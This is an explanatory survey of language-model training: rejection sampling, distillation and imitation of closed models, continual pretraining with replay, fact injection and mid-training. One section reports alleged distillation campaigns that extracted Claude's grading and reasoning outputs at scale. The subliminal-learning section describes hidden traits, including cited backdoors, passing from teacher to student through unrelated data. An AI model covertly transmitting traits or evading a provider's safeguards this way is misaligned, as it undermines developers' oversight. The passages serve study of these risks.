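Many developers use a training cycle based on discarding bad answers. The model attempts each problem several times, then trains on the answers that a checker marks correct. If the model solves a type of problem on 30 percent of attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94 percent, so nearly every such problem yields a correct answer to train on. After training, the model is more likely to get the answer right the first time, and the cycle can start again on harder problems. DeepSeek's R1 went through one round of this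 cycle.

The cycle can take a model past its starting point because the checker adds information. But the cycle is only as good as the checker, and a checker that checks only the final answer will also keep lucky guesses. Harder problems also take more attempts. If the model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, eight attempts will produce at least one correct answer less than 1 percent of the time, and a thousand attempts will do so only 63 percent of the time.

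When there is no way to check a model's answers, a developer can sample several answers to each question and keep the most common one. On questions with two possible answers, a model that is right 60 percent of the time reaches 73 percent with a majority vote of nine independent attempts, while one that is right 40 percent of the time falls to 27 percent. Voting therefore uses extra compute to produce better training examples where the model is already right more often than not, but it reinforces the model's errors elsewhere.

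### What imitation of closed models achieved

A developer that copies a competitor's model usually sees only the text it produces. In 2023 several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and concluded that their models nearly matched ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested this claim with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly from conversations that users had posted online.

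In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, human raters judged about 70 percent of the imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on all the automatic tests, which covered general knowledge, factual questions and programming, the models trained on broad conversations did no better than the base models they started from, and sometimes did worse. Using a larger base model helped, but adding more imitation data didn't.

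Gudibande and colleagues attribute the difference to style. The students had learned to write confident, well-organized answers, and raters without expert knowledge missed the errors. In one example, ChatGPT and the student both compared two reinforcement learning algorithms using an overview, a list and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct while the student's was entirely wrong.

Imitating ChatGPT on a single task worked much better. The team had ChatGPT write about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. Training on these pairs brought the student close to ChatGPT on that test.

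The R1 students of 2025 also learned only from text, but they did better than the paper's pessimistic title suggests, far outscoring GPT-4o on AIME. DeepSeek used stronger base models and about 4.3 billion tokens, nearly 30 times the largest imitation dataset of 2023. It also filtered the mathematics and programming answers for correctness and included the teacher's full reasoning in the text. A student that sees each step of a solution can learn a procedure that works on new problems, but it learns little from a short factual answer beyond that one fact.

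The most impressive results were on tests that matched the training data, mostly mathematics and programming. This is narrow imitation in the 2023 paper's sense, but of a much broader and more useful skill. The R1 results therefore show that imitation can copy more than style, but they don't show that a student acquires its teacher's abilities in fields missing from the data.

### What competitors may have taken from US models

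Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of training models on Claude's outputs, in violation of the company's terms of service.

| Accused developer | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Abilities targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Agent tasks, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
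| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |

MiniMax's alleged total is 16 times the number of examples that the R1 students trained on, and DeepSeek's is less than a fifth of that number. CyberScoop reports a separate accusation by Anthropic against Alibaba, involving 28.8 million interactions over six weeks.

The alleged requests suggest that a student can get more from a teacher's text than answers to imitate. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against a list of criteria, which makes Claude a source of rewards for reinforcement learning. A student can then practice on its own text, though a grade is much coarser feedback than a probability for every token. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and that Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Both efforts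 are consistent with the R1 results, in which the training text included the teacher's worked reasoning.

Anthropic counted exchanges and used account and network data to attribute them to companies. It didn't measure how much the exchanges improved the companies' models. It says that the Chinese laboratories' advances depend "in significant part" on American models, but testing that would require training the same model with and without Claude's outputs. Anthropic also reports that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, which suggests that MiniMax valued the outputs highly.

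Similar accusations followed. In July, SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, claimed Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs. Moonshot did not respond to CyberScoop's request for comment. By September 30, OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

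The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported on October 28 that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on outputs from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September. A Reuters summary in Deccan Chronicle, *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), identifies the models that benefited as Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, and attributes the story to people with direct knowledge. DeepSeek launched its upgrade on October 17. If the report is right, DeepSeek used a competitor's new flagship to train a model and released it within about six weeks of the flagship's launch, much less time than a large pretraining run takes.

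IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reports that no public technical evidence confirms the copying allegations. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reports that none of the three companies had commented, and that Anthropic said new safeguards had cut the volume of data extracted from Claude by about 90 to 99 percent.

Kimi K3's test results are indirect evidence of what such copying might leave out. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, the model scored close to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks. But in an independent British test, its cybersecurity skills were far behind those of the leading models, and its mathematics lagged too. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain both gaps. The newsletter Import AI (2026), discussing research by the UK AI Security Institute,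 similarly observes that open models can look strong but sometimes generalize less well than proprietary ones.

Based on Gudibande and colleagues' findings, one would expect uneven scores like these from a model trained on a competitor's outputs in selected fields. But a developer that tuned its model for popular benchmarks or had less compute could get the same scores without copying anyone, so the test results alone can't show whether Moonshot used distillation.

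Anthropic also warns that models made this way are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. This is plausible, because a student trained on coding answers gets few examples of the teacher refusing a dangerous request.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student can also acquire traits that its training data don't appear to contain. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the basic experiment:

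1. A researcher gives the teacher a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. The teacher responds to unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.
3. The student trains on those requests and responses, without seeing the instruction.
4. The researcher asks the student about subjects related to the trait, such as its favorite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal, even after the researchers filter out any explicit reference to it. The effect is most consistent when student and teacher come from the same model, and Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical reason. A simplified version shows the idea. Let w be the weights that both models start from, and let the teacher's trait be a small change d, so that the teacher's weights are w + d. On any input, the change shifts the teacher's outputs by about Jd, where the matrix J records how strongly each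 output responds to each weight. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is proportional to JᵀJd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|²

The student never moves away from the teacher and usually moves toward it, whatever the text is about, because a square can't be negative. This argument doesn't apply to a student that starts from different weights, because changing a given weight affects its outputs differently.

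*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) goes further and concludes that the effect requires the same starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found otherwise. They fine-tuned small base models to prefer an animal, had them write number sequences, and trained students on those sequences under many settings. As a control, they trained other students on numbers from a model without the preference.

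| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gain is the rise in the probability of naming the animal, in percentage points. All rows but the last are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters. A shared starting model isn't necessary, then, but the effect is usually very small without one. There were exceptions, including a gain of 61 points in one run where both the starting weights and the data order differed.

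It is also unclear what in the numbers carries the trait. Earlier studies reported that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroyed the effect, which suggested that the signal lay in how the numbers were arranged. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia, 40 to 92 percent of the effect survived, compared with only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models with about 1 billion parameters.

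On-policy distillation also transmits preferences, and in fewer training steps. Tang and colleagues had the student continue ordinary documents, with any mention of the preferred animal screened out. A few hundred texts, reused many times, produced about 90 percent of the effect of 20,000. When they also excluded animal names from the loss, the effect shrank sharply but didn't disappear.

This matters to developers who merge specialists into one student, because the specialists often start from the same base model as the student. A student that learns from a competitor's text usually starts from different weights, so this kind of transfer should be much weaker, though it may still occur. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary prose, which can carry more hidden hints than numbers can.

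Other follow-ups report that more kinds of traits can pass from teacher to student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students also pick up traits similar to the teacher's. For example, a teacher that prefers emerald can also make a student more likely to give related answers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which students acquired abilities and backdoors (hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers).

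Testing a teacher's behavior may not reveal how much of that behavior its students will pick up. Tang and colleagues used synthetic documents to train teachers to prefer bears, and varied where in each document the statements about bears appeared. Teachers preferred bears about as strongly whether the statements came at the start or the end, but students picked up much less of the preference when the statements came at the start.

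## How can new data be added to a finished model without erasing old knowledge?

A language model uses the same weights to predict many kinds of text. Training a finished model on new data adjusts those weights to fit that data, and nothing in the ordinary loss preserves the model's performance on the old data. Researchers call the resulting damage catastrophic forgetting. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) show it in a model of 2 million parameters that learned to add numbers, then to reverse digits, sort them and add modulo 1,000. As the model learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed.

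The learning rate makes it hard to add new data without erasing old knowledge. Pretraining usually ends with the rate at about a tenth of its peak, and the model then learns new data slowly. Marek and colleagues found that, at low rates, halving the rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model needs to learn the new data equally well. Raising the rate speeds up both learning and forgetting.

### Re-warming, re-decaying and replay

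The standard method for updating a model has three parts:

1. Re-warming raises the learning rate from its final value to somewhere near its pretraining peak, usually over the first 1 percent of the new training.
2. Re-decaying lowers the rate again over the rest of the run.
3. Replay mixes text like the original training data into each batch, so that changes that damage old knowledge raise the loss.

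Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, tried re-warming and re-decaying the learning rate without replay. They took a 410-million-parameter model pretrained on 300 billion tokens of the Pile dataset and trained it on 297 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer dataset from similar sources. Every re-warmed model finished with a lower loss on SlimPajama than a model trained from scratch on SlimPajama alone, so the earlier pretraining still helped. But a higher peak learning rate made the model forget more of the Pile.

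Re-warming the learning rate caused some of the damage by itself. When Gupta and colleagues re-warmed it and kept training the model on the Pile, the loss on the Pile also rose and had not recovered after 50 billion tokens. Re-warming therefore suits large updates better than small ones. In the SlimPajama runs, a model trained at a constant learning rate was ahead for the first 100 billion tokens, but the re-warmed models later overtook it.

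Many of the same researchers then added replay. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, tested a mild shift, from the Pile to 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, and a strong one, from the Pile to 200 billion tokens of German web text. They kept the length of each run fixed, so every replayed token took the place of a new one. For comparison, they trained models from random weights on the old and new data together. The results for German come from models with 405 million parameters:

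| Training | Loss on the Pile | Loss on German | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, no replay | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| German, 1% replay | 2.83 | 1.12 | 1.97 |
| German, 5% replay | 2.57 | 1.12 | 1.85 |
| German, 10% replay | 2.46 | 1.13 | 1.80 |
| German, 25% replay | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| German, 50% replay | 2.24 | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| Both datasets from scratch | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

Before the update, the model's loss on the Pile was 2.17, which means it gave the correct next token a probability of about 11 percent (as a geometric average). Without replay, that probability fell to 3 percent. When replay made up a quarter of the training, the probability ended at almost 10 percent, and the loss on German rose only slightly.

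The mild shift needed less replay. With 5 percent replay, the loss on the Pile was 2.23, compared with 2.44 without replay, and the loss on SlimPajama barely changed. An updated model with about 10 billion parameters also came close to one trained from scratch, with an average loss of 1.89 against 1.87. The gap was somewhat larger on the old data, where the updated model's loss was 1.79 and the from-scratch model's was 1.72.

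The German update took 200 billion tokens, on top of the 300 billion used in the original pretraining. Training from scratch on both datasets took 500 billion, so both models saw the same total. The developer saves compute by not repeating the first 300 billion tokens, and saves more with each further update.

A developer that kept a checkpoint from before the final decay can skip the re-warming. Ibrahim and colleagues report that DeepSeek resumed training its V2 model from such a checkpoint in 2024, with 30 percent replay. The model became much better at writing code and kept most of its ability with ordinary language. But the additional training used 6 trillion tokens, more than all of Olmo 3's pretraining.

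### What replay does, and how to do it without the old data

Replay can also help a model learn the new data. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 million tokens of mathematics, code or instructions. Mixing in the right share of general web text helped as much as having up to 1.87 times as much new data. They also found gains in 8-billion-parameter models, including a 2 percent improvement in answering questions in Basque. Replay helped most when the model had seen little of the new kind of data during pretraining.

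Developers using someone else's open model often can't replay its pretraining data, because few companies publish it. Marek and colleagues found that text generated by the model itself can serve as a substitute. Given only the marker that opens a text, Llama 3.2 1B writes passages that resemble its pretraining data, such as the opening of a medical study or a retelling of Cinderella. The researchers trained this model on Verilog, a language for designing chips, while penalizing any change in its probabilities on those passages. This nearly eliminated forgetting. The method amounts to distillation with the earlier version of the model as the teacher.

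Replaying another developer's data without this penalty made the forgetting worse. Marek and colleagues suggest that the ordinary loss forced the model to learn the unfamiliar replay text as well as Verilog.

Replay also can't add capacity to a model that has none to spare. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter, until its weights could hold little more. It could then improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with the penalty. A model of the same design trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without losing English.

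### Eleven years of monthly updates

Ibrahim and colleagues mostly studied single large updates. If a developer updates its model every month, small losses could add up. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested repeated updates using 114 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, taken between May 2013 and July 2024. They pretrained models with 1 billion or 3 billion parameters on 110 billion tokens from the first snapshot, then trained them on the other 113 in order. In the longest runs, which used 440 billion tokens in total, each update used about 2.9 billion.

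In every update, Li and colleagues raised the learning rate and then lowered it again. The best fixed peak was a thirtieth of the pretraining peak, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues recommend returning to roughly the pretraining peak. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to their smaller, more frequent updates. They also tried lowering the peak from one update to the next, and drawing half of each update's tokens from older snapshots.

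| Method, 3 billion parameters | Older months | Current month |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed peak, no replay | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| Falling peak, no replay | 0.058 | −0.002 |
| Fixed peak, half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Falling peak, half replay | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Retraining from scratch about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 |

Each figure is the average loss on web pages from those months, minus the loss of a model trained from scratch on data up to July 2024, so lower is better. Lowering the peak learning rate over successive updates reduced forgetting somewhat, and replaying old data reduced it much more. Using both matched the retrained models on older pages and beat them on current ones, partly because the latest retrained model could be two years out of date.

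Another replay rule divided each update's tokens equally among all the months seen so far. It protected old knowledge just as well, but by the last update less than 1 percent of the tokens came from the current month, and the models learned recent pages poorly.

The paper's main result is that updating a model takes 2.6 times less compute than retraining. The retraining schedule trains seven models from scratch, the first on 110 billion tokens and the last on 220 billion. Together they use 1.16 trillion tokens, which is 2.6 times the continual run's 440 billion.

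A developer that needs only the July 2024 model can train it from scratch on 220 billion tokens, half of what the continual run used. Li and colleagues also tested continual updates totaling 220 billion tokens, and those models still had a higher loss than models trained from scratch on the same number. The 2.6-fold saving therefore applies only to a developer that would otherwise retrain repeatedly. That developer also gets a current model every month instead of every two years.

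The continual models did worse than the retrained models on some tests, even with twice the tokens. On a set of 22 standard tasks, the last retrained model scored 50.6 and the best continual model scored 50.1. The continual model with falling peaks and half replay scored 49.3, compared with 48.5 for the original 2013 model. The starting point may explain part of this gap, because the 2013 model reached only 49.9 when the researchers trained it on all the later months at once. Retrained models also did better on the documentation of NumPy, a software library for numerical work.

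Replay hurt in fields that change quickly, raising the loss on answers from Stack Overflow, a site for programmers' questions, and on the documentation of PyTorch, a machine learning library released in 2016. Much of the replayed text was written before PyTorch existed. Replay helped on mathematics questions and on NumPy, which dates from 1995. The best share of replay depends on how quickly knowledge in a field goes out of date, and a general-purpose model covers both fast-changing and slow-changing fields.

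### Updating current models

The TiC-LM models are small and lightly trained by current standards. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) updated six widely used open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using educational web pages collected after each model's training data ended. The main dataset had only 6 billion tokens, about 1/700 of the number used to pretrain OLMo 2 7B. Five of the six models got better at answering questions about later news, and average scores on 13 general tests changed by at most one percentage point. A lower-quality dataset almost seven times as large added little.

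Five of the six also got better at questions about events before their cutoff, probably because the snapshots acted as hidden replay. Only 30 to 40 percent of the web addresses in each snapshot were new, and the rest had appeared in earlier ones. Updating a model with fresh web pages is therefore an easy case, and the result is little evidence about data that doesn't overlap with the old.

The models also forgot a good deal that the averages don't show. On true-or-false questions about later events, OLMo 2 7B changed 25 percent of its answers from wrong to right and 13 percent from right to wrong. Across 191 comparisons, models lost about 0.6 previously correct answers for each new one they gained. Some of these changes must come from guessing, since a guess on a true-or-false question is right half the time. But the pattern was consistent, and no learning rate avoided it. For one model,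 the best rate for learning facts was about a tenth of the best rate for general tests, so a single run couldn't be ideal for both.

Öncel and colleagues fine-tuned two of the updated models to follow instructions and found that both kept the new knowledge. They recommend updating the base model and then post-training it. This means repeating post-training after each update. For Olmo 3, that stage took about nine days, far longer than training on 6 billion tokens would.

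Data from a specialized field causes more forgetting than fresh web pages. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, trained models with 4 to 35 billion parameters on legal or German text and looked for a better way to choose what to replay. Their program repeatedly scores a pool of candidate texts:

score of a new text = current loss − loss of a specialist already trained on the new data

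score of an old text = current loss − loss before the update began

The first score measures how much the model still has to learn from a text, and the second measures how much it has forgotten. The program then trains the model on the highest-scoring half of the pool. At the start, all the old texts score zero, so the model trains on new data. As it forgets, old texts score higher and are replayed, especially those on the subjects it is forgetting most.

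On legal text, a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way learned as much as one with a fixed 10 percent replay share. Its loss on general text rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125, and its scores on general tests fell by 4.9 points instead of 6.7. *When to Review* (2026) proposes a similar idea, giving each old example its own review schedule, as people do with flashcards in spaced repetition.

However, the comparison with fixed replay matched the number of training tokens, but selection takes extra compute. By the usual rule of thumb, scoring two texts for each one used increases training compute by two-thirds. The developer must also train the specialist first. A fixed share is simpler and may be good enough. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) used 20 percent replay while training NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super on new data. After 65 billion tokens, the averages for knowledge,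 mathematics, code and common sense had each moved by no more than 1.2 points, and raising replay to 40 percent brought no clear benefit.

### Why facts are harder to add than style

Almost every sentence in a set of legal documents shows how lawyers write, so a model picks up the style quickly. But a particular fact may take up only a few tokens on a single page. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band et al., 2024) cites evidence that a model must see a fact in hundreds or thousands of different forms to learn it. One reason is that models often learn a statement in only one direction, so a model trained on "A is B" may be unable to answer a question that starts from B.

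Yang and colleagues tried to teach Llama 3 8B the contents of 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens. They tested the model on 4,609 multiple-choice questions, which it had to answer without seeing the texts. Training on the texts themselves lowered its score. Training on many paraphrases of them helped, but the gains diminished quickly because the paraphrases were too similar.

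EntiGraph generates training data from a document in two steps. First, a language model lists the people, places and ideas in the document. It then writes a new passage about how two or three of them are related, and repeats this for many combinations. A document with 20 such items has 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so a short text can yield a lot of varied training data. The passages contain no new information, but they spell out connections that the original only implies, such as a link between A and C when the document only links A to B and B to C.

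EntiGraph turned the 1.3 million tokens into 455 million. Training the model on these, with some replay, raised its accuracy from 39.5 to 56.2 percent. Letting the original model look up relevant passages instead (retrieval) raised accuracy to 60.4 percent, and combining the two methods raised it to 62.6 percent.

*Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the accuracy of several rewriting methods, including EntiGraph, levels off below that of retrieval. Mixing rewritten documents with synthetic questions and explained answers overcame this limit, and the full method beat retrieval in five of six tests. Larger models needed less text. To match retrieval, a 14-billion-parameter model would need about 102 times as many tokens as the original documents contained, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model 813 times as many, though both figures are extrapolated from runs that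 stopped at around 50 times.

The rewriting can take more compute than the training. In the largest experiment, a model with 70 billion parameters wrote 700 million tokens to train a model with 8 billion parameters. By the usual rule of thumb, writing the text took about three times as much compute as training the smaller model on it once.

### False answers after training on new facts

A model that has only partly learned a fact may give a false answer instead of answering that it doesn't know. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues as evidence that fine-tuning on new knowledge makes models hallucinate more. A plausible explanation is that this training rewards a model for confidently giving answers it has no basis for, and the model then does the same on other questions.

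The form of the training data seems to matter. Yang and colleagues asked their models to summarize the articles from memory, then had GPT-4 check each claim. When asked for more detail, the model trained on the original texts added many false claims but few important true ones. The model trained on EntiGraph data added more important true claims and only a few false ones.

Lin and colleagues found that their own models sometimes gave wrong but plausible answers. When asked who won a certain scientific award in 2010, one partly trained model answered Geoffrey Hinton, who had won it in another year according to the same document. The model had learned which people won the award, but not the year each of them won it.

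### Adding an encyclopedia

Lin and colleagues have the model generate its own training text by proposing ways to study a document, such as making a timeline or quizzing itself, and then applying them. After training on text generated this way from a small set of Wikipedia articles, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 66 percent of obscure questions about them, the same share as when it was given the articles in its prompt. When it was trained repeatedly on the raw articles instead, it answered only 16 percent correctly.

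This worked less well as the number of articles grew. With 16 times as many, still less than 2 percent of Wikipedia, the model recalled far fewer of the original facts. Raising the learning rate 30-fold increased its capacity to absorb facts but damaged its older skills. Making replay a large share of the training data then restored those skills and, unexpectedly, the recall of new facts.

Lin and colleagues generated 1 trillion tokens of study material from all of Wikipedia, added 1 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining data, and trained the model on the mixture four times. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, rose from 7.3 to 23.5 percent, close to the 24.9 percent of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. But the update took 8 trillion tokens, more than half of the roughly 15 trillion in Llama 3.1's original pretraining, so adding facts on that scale saves little time over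 training from scratch.

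## What does mid-training change, and why does it come late in training?

Mid-training usually takes far fewer tokens than the 8 trillion that Lin and colleagues used to add Wikipedia's facts. It mainly targets skills, such as solving math problems or writing code, and every worked solution gives the model practice. The number of tokens still varies widely. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 150 billion mid-training tokens for Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model, or 2.5 percent of its next-token training, and 3.2 trillion for the small open model SmolLM3, or 29 percent.

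### Why the loss falls with the learning rate

Many developers use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises from near zero during a short warmup, stays constant for most of the run, then falls during a short final phase called annealing. The loss declines slowly while the rate is constant and drops quickly once the rate starts to fall, even if the data stay the same.

A simple model explains much of the drop. Each batch is only a small sample of the data, so every change to the weights contains some random error. Suppose the loss depends on a single weight x as ½hx², where the curvature h measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of the best value, zero. With a learning rate of η, each step replaces x with

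x − η(hx + e)

where e is a random error with variance s². The term hx pulls the weight toward zero, and the errors keep knocking it away. When ηh is small, these effects balance at an average excess loss of about

ηs² / 4

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore removes nine-tenths of the excess.

The same model shows why developers don't use a low learning rate from the start. Each step shrinks a weight's distance to its best value by a fraction ηh. At a rate of 0.1, a weight with a curvature of 1 halves its distance in about 7 steps, while a weight with a curvature of 0.001 needs about 6,900. High-curvature weights therefore soon stop improving and only fluctuate, while low-curvature weights keep improving throughout the stable phase. Lowering the rate to 0.01 reduces the fluctuations within a few hundred steps but makes the low-curvature weights improve ten times more slowly. Real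 networks have billions of interacting weights, so this is only an illustration.

The final phase is also a good place for a developer's best data, because little training follows that could overwrite what the model learns. Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that models memorize most strongly near the end of training, so the Olmo team focused on removing test questions from its mid-training and long-context data.

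### Many endings for one run

The common cosine schedule lowers the learning rate over the whole planned run, so the developer has to choose the run's length in advance. Olmo 3 used this kind of schedule, and when the team lengthened the 7-billion-parameter model's run from 5 trillion to 5.93 trillion tokens, it had to stretch the second half of the schedule. With a constant rate, a developer can start the final phase from any checkpoint, and can run several final phases from the same checkpoint.

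Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OctoThinker*, did this with Llama models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model at a constant learning rate on 200 billion tokens, mostly web pages about mathematics. From the resulting checkpoint, they continued training in three ways, each for 20 billion tokens with a falling learning rate. One used short worked solutions, one used long solutions that included self-correction, and one used both. This took 260 billion tokens per model size, whereas three full runs would have taken 660 billion.

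The Olmo team tests individual datasets with small trials that it calls microanneals. A typical trial trains a pretrained checkpoint on 10 billion tokens, half from the new dataset and half from the web. For many datasets, the team also runs a trial of the same length on web text alone. In more than 80 trials, it tested 25 sources of mathematical text and kept five. The team developed its recipe on models with at most 7 billion parameters, so 80 trials of 10 billion tokens would take no more than about 3 percent of the compute for pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model.

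In one trial, training on math web pages rewritten by a language model raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 18.5 points over the checkpoint before the trial. Some of that gain may come from the falling learning rate. In a stricter comparison, where the baseline was a trial on other math and code data, adding examples of skills such as checking an answer or backtracking from a mistake raised the math score by about 14 points. Trials also ruled out four of five synthetic datasets from NVIDIA, which had looked promising but did worse than ordinary text.

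Data can score well in a trial because they resemble the test. The team made one of its five math sources by generating 100 variations on each of MATH's 7,500 training problems. This source raised the MATH score by 13.2 points, but some of that gain may not carry over to other kinds of mathematics.

The most promising datasets went into full mid-training runs of 100 billion tokens. Over five rounds, the average math score rose from 47.4 to 57.1. The team also compared its final mixture with two more specialized ones:

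| Mid-training mixture | Math | Code | Multiple choice, non-science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted toward general questions | 27.5 | 11.9 | 78.1 |
| Weighted toward math, code and reasoning | 60.8 | 35.6 | 69.6 |
| Final mixture | 57.3 | 31.2 | 77.4 |

The choice of ending can therefore more than double a model's math score, at a cost of a few percent of the pretraining compute.

### Preparing a model for reinforcement learning

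Reinforcement learning strengthens approaches that a model already tries some of the time, so its results depend on the base model. Wang and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning to Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B. Qwen's answers gradually became longer and more accurate. Llama tended to write a final answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit, and its scores barely improved. The difference probably comes from the models' pretraining data, which neither developer has published.

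The researchers then tried to make Llama respond to reinforcement learning as Qwen does. In mid-training runs of 20 billion tokens, the quality of the math web pages strongly affected the gains from later reinforcement learning. One dataset led to large gains, while a popular alternative led to only marginal ones. Adding long worked solutions helped further but made the reinforcement learning unstable. Answers suddenly grew longer and scores fell. Raising the limit on answer length in stages, from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, kept the training stable.

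Before reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 10.6 percent on four math tests. The constant-rate phase raised this to 21.7 percent, and the three endings raised it further, to 23.5 percent with long solutions, 25.5 percent with short ones and 27.3 percent with both. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on long solutions went from worst of the three to best and matched Qwen2.5 3B, so a developer who chose an ending by the earlier scores would have discarded the best one.

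Part of this improvement comes from distillation. Half of the long solutions came from a dataset distilled from DeepSeek's models, and Wang and colleagues leave doing without such data to future work. The experiment covers only mathematics, where it shows that mid-training with help from a stronger model can make up for a weakness in pretraining.

*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach on seven base models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, from the Granite, Llama, Mistral and Nemotron-H families. Each model trained on about 27 billion tokens of web pages, conversations and worked solutions. It compared data mixtures that covered math alone, math and code, or math, code and science. The scores below are averages across the three fields for models trained on all three.

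| Model | Base | After mid-training | After reinforcement learning too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.5 | 21.1 | 29.7 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 11.2 | 29.5 | 41.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.2 | 25.1 | 35.1 |

Reinforcement learning improved the models much less without mid-training. Granite ended about 37 points lower in math and 14 points lower in code than it did with mid-training, and most of the base models stayed near zero on the AIME competition problems.

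Runwal and colleagues conclude that the choice of data matters more in mid-training than in reinforcement learning. Granite averaged 36.2 when trained on math and code in both stages. Adding science to the reinforcement learning changed the average to 36.0, whereas adding it to the mid-training raised it to 41.8. The whole gain came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, where the score rose from 35.5 to 52.9. Code gained less than a point and math lost about one. The result is good evidence that a model should be trained on a subject before reinforcement learning begins, but it is little help in choosing among several good math datasets.

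In Granite, mid-training changed about 91 percent of the weights by more than 1 percent, while reinforcement learning changed about 4 percent of them by that much. Reinforcement learning changed the weights by about the same amount whether or not the model had been mid-trained, but the results were very different. The researchers suggest that mid-training moves the weights to a point where small changes can help, but they haven't established the cause.

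Mid-training damaged some abilities. PRISM used texts of up to 8,000 tokens, and Granite's score at finding information in inputs of 128,000 tokens fell from 59.1 to 6.5. Averaging in a small share of the base model's weights, then training briefly on long documents, raised the score to 42.2. More training wasn't always better. For a 3-billion-parameter model, 10.5 billion tokens of math and code raised the math average from 26.3 to 40.2. Tripling the tokens added only another 2.2 points and lowered the code score.

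### When to introduce the new data

The best time to start mid-training is less clear than common practice suggests. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, trained small models (70 million to 1 billion parameters) on 128 billion tokens. They began replacing some of the web text with specialized data at different points in training, then fine-tuned each model on a specific task and measured its loss.

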